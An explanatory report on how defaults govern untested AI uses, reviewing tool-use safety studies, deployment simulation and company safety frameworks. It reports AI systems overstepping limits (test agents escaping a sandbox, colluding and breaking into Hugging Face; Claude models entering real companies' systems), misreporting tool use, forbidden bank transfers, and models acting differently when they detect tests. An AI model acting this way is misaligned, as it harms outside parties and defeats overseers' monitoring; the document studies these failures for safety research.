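# Default permissions for AI uses that no evaluation has covered

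## What is an untested use, and what can the default be?

A default permission is the rule that applies to a use of an AI model when no test has covered that use and nobody has made a decision about it. AI developers evaluate their models before release, and customers, regulators and the developers' own staff rely on the results. But people use models in far more ways than anyone tests. The default determines whether an untested use may start at once, may start within limits, or must wait for an assessment. Governments and companies faced the same question about medicines, machines and computer files long before AI.

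A company builds a language model and tests it as a text chatbot. Testers ask it questions and check whether it gives dangerous instructions or makes up facts. The results are good, and the company releases the chatbot. Some months later, a customer connects the same model to a web browser and an email account so that it can book travel and answer routine messages. The model hasn't changed, but a wrong answer that the user could once ignore can now become an email to a client or a non-refundable ticket. Anyone who knows the email address can also send text to the model, which only the user could do in the chatbot. Should the customer be allowed to use the model this way when the testers examined none of these risks?

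### Model, system and deployment context

The example depends on the difference between a model and a system, because the customer kept the model and built a new system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models joined to other components for practical use. The report classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Some of the added software, called scaffolding, lets a model plan and act over many steps.

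The same email assistant can serve a florist or a bank's fraud desk, so the system alone does not determine what can go wrong. The deployment context includes the tools and data a model has, how much it does without approval and for how long, who its users are, what is at stake, and who can step in. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment environment" for nearly the same thing. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) uses "context of use" to mean both the environment where a system is active and the social role that people give it there. The role is easy to forget because an assistant that drafts replies for a person to send and one that sends them itself may differ by a single setting.

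Giving a model new tools is the most obvious way to change its context without changing the model. The set-up can even affect test scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5–20 percentage points between test formats.

Longer unsupervised runs are harder to spot, because nobody has to announce them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it stops. The median stretch stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Users' habits probably explain part of it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but people with fewer than 50 sessions chose full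 automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply stopped watching. The longest runs shortened somewhat after mid-January, and the user base was growing fast, so the figures don't isolate one cause. Still, a test of Claude Code with approval at every step would match a typical user's practice less closely as that user gained experience.

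Users can change too. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations test single prompts and responses without considering who the user is, although safety depends on who is asking and why. Diet advice that suits a healthy adult can hurt someone with an eating disorder. The stakes can also change. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at the US National Science Foundation workshop said a water spill by a robot does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. They also pointed to scale, since one bad driver causes less harm than a fleet of autonomous cars with the same fault.

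Using a model inside the company that built it is also a change of context, and outsiders rarely see this use. A model that writes the developer's code or helps run its research can reach systems that no chatbot customer can.

### Evaluation, coverage and clearance

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after deployment. Some evaluations measure capabilities (what a model can do), and others measure propensities (what it tends to do, such as flatter or deceive). Both kinds are run under particular conditions, with certain tools, prompts and time limits.

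The coverage of an evaluation is the set of deployment contexts about which it gives direct evidence. A use of a model is untested when its context lies outside the coverage of every evaluation done on that model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the behaviours and capabilities that matter from those that evaluation has adequately characterised. It argues that a gap between the two can weaken control even when capability does not increase, because a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that surround it in deployment.

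Coverage is less clear-cut in practice than in the notation. No real conversation repeats a test exactly, so someone has to judge whether a use is close enough to count as tested, and test results do not always carry over even to settings that look similar. Coverage is also hard to state unless the testers wrote down the context before testing. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues for this, partly because evaluators otherwise attribute to the model effects that came from the workflow, the incentives or the way people worked with it.

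Clearance is a decision by a company or regulator to let people use a model or product, with or without stated limits. It need not match coverage, since a company may test twenty contexts and clear five, or test one and clear the model for general use. *Acceptable Misalignment* proposes a way to match the two, in which experts in a particular context work from the developer's documentation, list the incidents that could occur there, and decide what the system should and should not do. This is slow, and general-purpose models are often used in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, which have so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. So there will always be untested uses, and some default always applies to them, even if nobody chose it.

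### Four defaults

Four starting positions cover most of what companies and regulators do.

| Default | The email assistant on day one | Who must bring evidence | Who pays while evidence is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default-deny: forbid until assessed | Off | The company that wants the use | The company, and customers who would have benefited |
| Default-permit: allow until shown harmful | On | Users, researchers or authorities who suspect harm | People exposed to the harm |
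| Staged access: open to a few under monitoring, then widen or stop | On for some | The company, at each stage | Early users carry the risk; the others wait |
| Presume the strictest risk category | Under the heaviest procedure | The company, to show that a lighter category fits | The company, above all the first with a new kind of product |

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the first two as rules about the burden of proof. The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a possible danger before science has settled how large it is. Countries that require approval before sale treat a product as dangerous until businesses do the scientific work to show that it is safe. Without such a requirement, users or public authorities may have to show that the product is dangerous. The second arrangement is usual in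 Europe, and *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's law portal EUR-Lex, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. The Commission accepted that authorities might shift the burden to a producer in a specific case, but declined to make that a general rule. It also cautioned that a total ban may not always be a proportionate response.

Delay does some harm under both defaults. Default-deny makes people wait longer for the product, while default-permit makes it take longer to stop. The people harmed by a delay in stopping it may never have chosen to use the product, like a client who receives a mistaken email from an assistant that someone else connected.

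Staged access produces evidence from the use as it happens. This works only if someone monitors the use and the harm appears among the first few users, before access widens. If each message independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, a trial of 1,000 messages has about a 1% chance of showing one.

US medical device law offers a clear example of the strictest-category presumption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, and class III, the strictest, requires premarket approval. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) explains that a new type of device falls into class III automatically, whatever its risk. The maker can then ask for class I or II by showing that lighter controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the agency must decide within 120 days. If it agrees,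 the maker may sell the device immediately. Later makers can cite the device as a precedent, so the first applicant pays for evidence that also helps its competitors. Congress created this process in 1997 to spare the agency and the industry unnecessary expense, and in 2012 it let makers apply directly, without the preliminary review previously required. As under default-deny, the maker cannot sell the device at first, but here it can get permission by proving that the device belongs in a lighter category.

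### Silence, exclusion and two kinds of list

If the company's terms prohibit customers from letting the model send email, that use is explicitly excluded, and the customer in the example is breaking the terms. If the terms never mention email, the default determines whether the use is allowed.

Even a careful safety document can leave it unclear which uses it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found the document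 unusually explicit for a safety case, but they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant some teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail, or whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may well have had answers in-house. But an employee who had only the public document and wanted to give the model a mailbox would have found nothing in it that permitted or prohibited doing so.

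A permitted-use list prohibits every use it leaves out, while a prohibited-use list permits every use it leaves out. (The "intended purpose" in EU product law works partly like a permitted-use list.) If the terms for the chatbot model permit "answering customers' questions in text", the email assistant is prohibited. If they instead prohibit fraud, malware and harassment, the assistant is permitted, along with everything else that nobody thought of. An organisation that publishes both lists, without saying how it treats uses that appear on neither, has not set a default.

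### Where default-deny comes from

The classic argument for permitted lists comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for guarding stored information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. A user starts with no access to a file, and the system identifies the conditions for granting it. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed the original page to a computer security class.

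One reason given for denying access by default is that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if those stay inaccessible. Another is that mistakes are easier to detect. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and people quickly notice that. An error in a mechanism that excludes tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed because normal work seldom includes attempts to use improper access. If the email assistant's customer leaves the calendar off a permitted list, she finds out the first time she asks for a meeting. If she leaves "delete messages" off a prohibited list, she may not find out until the assistant has emptied a folder.

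*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency. The exit also shows a limit of the principle, because the door has to open in a fire.

Massacci's general objection, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, is that the 1975 argument depends on the unstated assumption that the point of a system is to use information. In that case refusal is safe, because a user whose request fails keeps whatever she had before. But when software controls physical things, refusal can leave nobody in control of them. He describes a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection in a cyberattack and rebooted repeatedly to restore it, until the heating shut down. After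 a freezing week, people had to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. He suggests things might have been worse if the software had also refused manual access.

This objection applies to some AI uses and not others. If the customer may not connect the chatbot to her email, she answers her own mail as before and loses the time it would have saved her. Cutting off an assistant that has run her office for a year, halfway through a chain of bookings, is riskier. The point about noticing wrongful refusals is also weaker outside computing. A locked-out user sees an error message and knows whom to call, but a patient who would have benefited from a medical use of AI gets no such signal if no company ever submitted it for approval. That wrongful refusal can go unnoticed for as long as a wrongful permission.

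## Does passing a test in one setting predict behaviour in another?

If people later use a model the way its testers did, we can calculate fairly exactly how much a clean test result shows about its failure rate. A model that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. That chance falls as p rises, and by convention the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which it reaches 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure put the upper bound at 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

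The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. It also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. Most important here, the bound applies to later use only if the trials come from the same mix of situations.

Suppose all 3,000 trials took place in chat, and email then makes up 5% of use. The trials contain no direct evidence about email, so they are consistent with the model failing there every time. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is therefore 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.1%. Three million clean chat trials would lower it only to 5.0%. But 300 clean email trials would bound the email failure rate at 1% and the overall rate at about 0.15% (with roughly 90% confidence, since both bounds have to hold).

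The 5.1% is the worst case if we don't assume that the model behaves the same way with email as it does in chat. It isn't a forecast, since nobody expects the email assistant to fail every time. How safe it is to assume similar behaviour depends partly on whether the test measured what the model can do or what it tends to do.

### Why capability results carry over better

Testers who measure a dangerous capability try to find the most that a model can do. They give it the best tools available, plenty of time and many attempts, and they often switch off safeguards. If the model still can't do the task, it probably can't do it as a chatbot with fewer tools either. But failure in a less favourable setting doesn't predict failure in a more favourable one. A model that fails to break into a practice network by text alone may succeed once it can run code.

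Testing a single agent can underestimate what a group of agents can do, even if testers give that agent every tool they have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), pooling their work amplified their capabilities well beyond what any one agent might have achieved alone.

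A model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, depends on its instructions, what it reads during the task and how hard the task is. Changing any of these can push its behaviour in either direction, so there is no most favourable setting in which to test propensity. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting one set of cybersecurity exercises. The rate for the same model could fall more than 100-fold when it ran inside ChatGPT's production software with its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

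That result is good news about ChatGPT, but it also shows that a customer who builds her own product on the same model could learn little from a good result in ChatGPT. She writes her own system prompt and may use none of OpenAI's software around the model. An argument that a model is unable to do harm, like the one Google DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro, needs fewer assumptions about her product than an argument that the model is able to do harm but disinclined to.

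### The same requests in chat and with tools

Several research teams have directly tested whether models' tendency to refuse harmful requests in chat carries over to tool use. The early study that drew the most attention to the problem was *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024). The team assembled 100 harmful tasks for a web browser, each paired with a chat version. For example, one chat request was to write an email persuading someone to share a social security number, and the matching browser task was to write that email to a particular address. The team built imitation websites for 77 of the tasks so that the agents couldn't harm the public, and used an AI judge to decide whether each model had attempted the harmful behaviour.

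When asked directly, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. After people reworded the refused requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and an agent based on o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, attempted 63.

Browser agents read long web pages, which might have distracted the models from the harmful request. Kumar and colleagues tested this by adding a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the chat requests. Only Gemini 1.5 complied more often, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. The team suspected that companies train refusal mostly on short conversations and include few browser tasks. Some agents wrote that they couldn't help and then filled in the form.

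Other groups soon found similar gaps between how a model behaves on its own and how it behaves as an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues built a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them on its own. The survey also cites Saha and colleagues, who found that attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often on average when a model was wrapped in a coding agent.

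A chat request and a browser task differ in wording as well as in tools, so comparing them can't fully separate the effects of the two. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) kept the wording and the rules the same. It simulated a bank whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. The model could only respond in text in one condition, and also had a tool that moved money in the others. In one example, the model was asked to transfer $2,000 as an "internal correction". It cited the limit and refused when it didn't have the tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it did.

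Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in text. With the tool, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of scenarios, depending on the kind of pressure in the prompt, and in 63% of those with no added pressure at all. Mistral 7B was less consistent. It made no forbidden transfers without added pressure, but did so in 76% of scenarios that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. (The abstract credits both models with perfect compliance in text, but the results show Mistral breaking the rules in up to 18% of its written answers.)

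The violation rate in the same study depends on whether one counts attempts or completed violations. In scenarios that required some arithmetic, Yu and colleagues recorded attempted violations by Llama in 82% of cases when the bank blocked forbidden transfers, but completed violations in only 41% when the bank allowed them. The study covers only one narrow task and two older models, and its text condition could measure only what a model wrote, because there was no money to move.

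The best evidence for newer models comes from Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*. They tested how six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to attempts to extract protected data or misuse systems in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They scored the final written answer and the tool calls from the same run, with no separate chat condition, and looked for runs in which the model refused in words after making a forbidden call.

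With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden tool call in 79% of the runs that ended in a refusal, and Claude in 7%. With a prompt that urged caution, the figures ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Anyone who read only the final answers would have marked all of those runs as safe. But the scoring was strict. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that opened sensitive data counted as forbidden, so in some runs the model may have been gathering information before it refused.

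Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, returned to the paired design in October 2026 with five models that anyone can download. They wrote 2,304 prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure. Their main measure counts only harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and asks how often the same model made an unsafe tool call on the matched request. Without the extra pressure, the answer ranged from 10% to 52%. The rates also depended heavily on the system prompt:

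| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal, neutral prompt | The same, with safety reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but their refusal rates differed widely when they had tools. A tester who saw only the chat results would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other.

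Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to a pattern in a model's internal activity. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, a weaker pattern was associated with more unsafe calls. But restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model stop using tools altogether. The weaker pattern is therefore at most part of the explanation. The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

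All these rates apply to requests that researchers wrote to be harmful. Such requests are presumably a small part of anyone's email, so the rates can't replace the 100% in the earlier calculation. But they do undermine the assumption that a model which refuses in chat will also refuse with tools.

### When refusals carried over

Some models still behaved fairly cautiously when the setting changed. In the 2024 browser experiment, Kumar and colleagues found the smallest drops in refusals for agents based on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, which attempted only 11 and 10 of the 100 tasks when asked directly. Safety reminders nearly eliminated the gap for Gemma 3 (see table). In *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs with a neutral prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. With a cautious prompt, its figure rose to 95%.

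Much of Claude's lead came from not using its tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls just 11% to 24% of the time. Command R's low rates in the table have a similar explanation. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

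Not calling any tools is a good response to a harmful request, but an instruction to use tools can remove that protection. A customer whose email assistant keeps answering from memory, for example, will probably tell it to check the inbox first. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call fell from 31% to 16%. The same encouragement made DeepSeek V3.2 call fewer tools, however, and its share rose from 21% to 50%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

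Cartagena and Teixeira ran their tests in February 2026, and both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have had several successors. Companies may since have narrowed the gap by training on more agent tasks. A customer would need a test with tools to know whether that is true of her model.

### Replaying past conversations

Invented test requests are also weak because real users don't write like testers. A company that is replacing the model in an existing product can test the new model on conversations people had with the old one. OpenAI does this with Deployment Simulation, a method it introduced in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

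OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies contain a particular kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. It later applies the same grading to real traffic to check the forecast.

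Williams and colleagues tested the simulation on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving disallowed content and others involving misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tool use. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all tracked kinds with a change that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

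Predicting the actual rates was harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall, because many barely changed. The simulation was clearly more useful for the rates that did change. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do sums but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers can fix.

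Replay also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, which matters because a model that notices may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled as tests about 5% of the real conversations, about 5% of the simulated ones, and nearly all of the conventional evaluations.

#### Simulating the tools

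OpenAI needs only the text to replay a chat. But an agent's next step may depend on files, web pages or messages that have changed since the original run, and giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. So OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. If the agent asks to open a file, the second model writes what the agent would have seen.

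Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the second model the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated run side by side and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

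Other companies use simpler substitutes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents before release. Tools that only look things up may stay live, but any tool that would change something returns an invented response in the right format. The screening caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers, but it left side effects in the real systems untested. The email assistant's customer could use an imitation "send" button to see which message the model would send, but not what happens when a client replies.

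#### A use with no past

The email assistant shows why a new kind of use is hard to simulate. A company that has only run a chatbot has no record of its model opening a mailbox, reading a stranger's message and deciding whether to answer. It could add a mailbox to old chats, but those users asked for things that a chatbot can do. It could write imitation emails, but those would be invented tests. The model that simulates the tools would also have no earlier mailbox calls to imitate. Only people who already use the model that way can produce such a record, so somebody has to allow the use before the record can exist.

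When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat results are still informative, and outsiders can run this version of the test without OpenAI's private data. But WildChat differs from recent traffic mainly in age and users, whereas access to a mailbox changes what the model can do. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes of that kind. Their main forecasts also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who build products on OpenAI's models.

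Rare failures are a problem even with plenty of past traffic. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying more chats would help, but in the calculation with 5% email use it would shrink only the 0.1% and leave the other 5 percentage points unchanged.

### Tests that reached real systems

A safety test is itself a use of a model, with its own tools and stakes, and testers' assumptions about it can be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models in cybersecurity tests had entered outsiders' computer systems.

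OpenAI's case became public in July. The company was running exercises in which a model has to exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer, and had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. The testers relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer they had tested and validated, to keep the models off the internet. But the models found previously unknown flaws in a service the sandbox let them use, and got out. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, mainly to look for solutions to their exercises.

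OpenAI concluded that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also concluded that it had left out protections it used elsewhere. It was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

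People missed warnings as well. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says another team had seen signs as early as late May. The company now requires that reasoning be monitored in all tests that give its more capable models tools.

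In Anthropic's four cases, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the models could get online without breaking out. The same outside partner had built all the exercises, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation, and the company took this to reflect what they believed.

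The researchers changed their view after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In the unaltered reruns, it still interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit instruction from the user reduced it to zero. An internal research model had stopped in the original incident once it realised that the system was real, but continued in most reruns. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to abandon the task eight times.

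Anthropic now blames two tendencies of the models as well as the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company had seen milder forms of both before release, but nothing in its tests indicated behaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits, but it has since added one.

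In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the 30% figure to predict behaviour on the real internet. The models may have been reacting harmlessly to an obvious simulation or repeating the same biased reasoning, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

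Telling the model the truth about its internet connection doesn't guarantee that it will stay within its permissions either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and product safeguards add protection. It also searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and found no further case as serious as the four. But 481 million can't serve as the n in 3/n, because a first scan flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model without a connection could not have misused one.

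## What do AI companies' safety frameworks allow when a use has not been tested?

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. These frameworks rely on the idea that a missing ability, like a missing internet connection, rules out some harms in every use. If a model lacks the skill to help anyone make a biological weapon, it can't do so as a chatbot, as an email assistant or in any other role, so nobody has to test each role for that danger. The frameworks' main tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which they call for extra safeguards.

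One assessment against a threshold can set the default for thousands of uses. In a typical framework, the company may deploy a model that stays below the threshold, and new uses of it need no further approval (default-permit). If the model is above the threshold, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough before deploying it (default-deny). Neither default requires the company to assess an individual use, such as an email assistant. That assessment would require a reassessment trigger, which is a change that obliges the company to repeat or extend its work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use different triggers.

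### Google looks for changes in the model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of machine learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In each area, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need for each. It calls these minimums critical capability levels. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels in two of the areas, mostly for harm that would be significant but not severe.

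If a model reaches none of these levels, Google considers the risk of further development and deployment acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms. This permission applies to the model and isn't limited to listed contexts, so it extends to uses that no evaluation has covered.

This approach has some justification, because Google's evaluators try to find out what people could build with the model by adding scaffolding, computing power and other aids suited to the threat they are studying. If a model with good tools still can't help much with a cyberattack, giving it access to an email account probably won't change that. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

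Google does the full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Both conditions concern what the model can do, so a customer who connects an unchanged model to her mailbox does not trigger a new assessment. Google may learn of problems through its monitoring and then revise its assessment, but only after the use has begun.

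Once a model has reached a capability level, Google gives more weight to how large and public the deployment is, how well the safeguards work, and whether other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. It can also let a few trusted testers use a model without the full assessment if the responsible body inside Google accepts the remaining risk.

Fewer rules apply to use by employees. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by employees. Its rules on machine learning research and misalignment also cover "high-risk internal deployments". One level it tracks in this area is reached when a model is so capable of understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human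 control. After a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, taking high-risk internal uses into account.

### OpenAI also looks for changes in the conditions of use

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains a trigger that depends on context. The framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too.

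OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. This can include, for example, a significant change to how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers train it further, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or adding significant new features. Such a change counts only if it makes the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

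A mailbox might count as a significant new feature if OpenAI adds it to ChatGPT. If a customer builds the assistant herself on OpenAI's model, OpenAI has changed nothing and may not know what she has built. All three examples are things OpenAI would do itself.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The group only makes recommendations on safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. But someone has to bring the question to the group first, and a change that nobody considers significant goes ahead without the group's review.

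#### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which it described as a precaution. The agent could browse the web, run code and work in accounts that the user connected. A model meets the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, the safety document it publishes with a release, that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this for biological harm.

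In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to get results out of models. A test that fails to show High capability therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks it. OpenAI's safety advisory group judges all the evidence together and doesn't have to follow the test scores. The tools a model can use also matter. OpenAI's biology evaluations examine both what a system knows and whether it can do things like order materials over the internet, which an agent with a browser can attempt but a plain chatbot can't.

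So missing evidence counted against the agent, much as it counts against a new type of medical device in the United States. OpenAI still released the agent, with the safeguards required for a High-risk model. Those safeguards presumably burdened the company and people whose harmless biology questions were blocked, while everyone else got the product. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models in general could pose a High risk (Coulton, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, 2025).

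### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed to go beyond this framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Models under test broke into Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company plans to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

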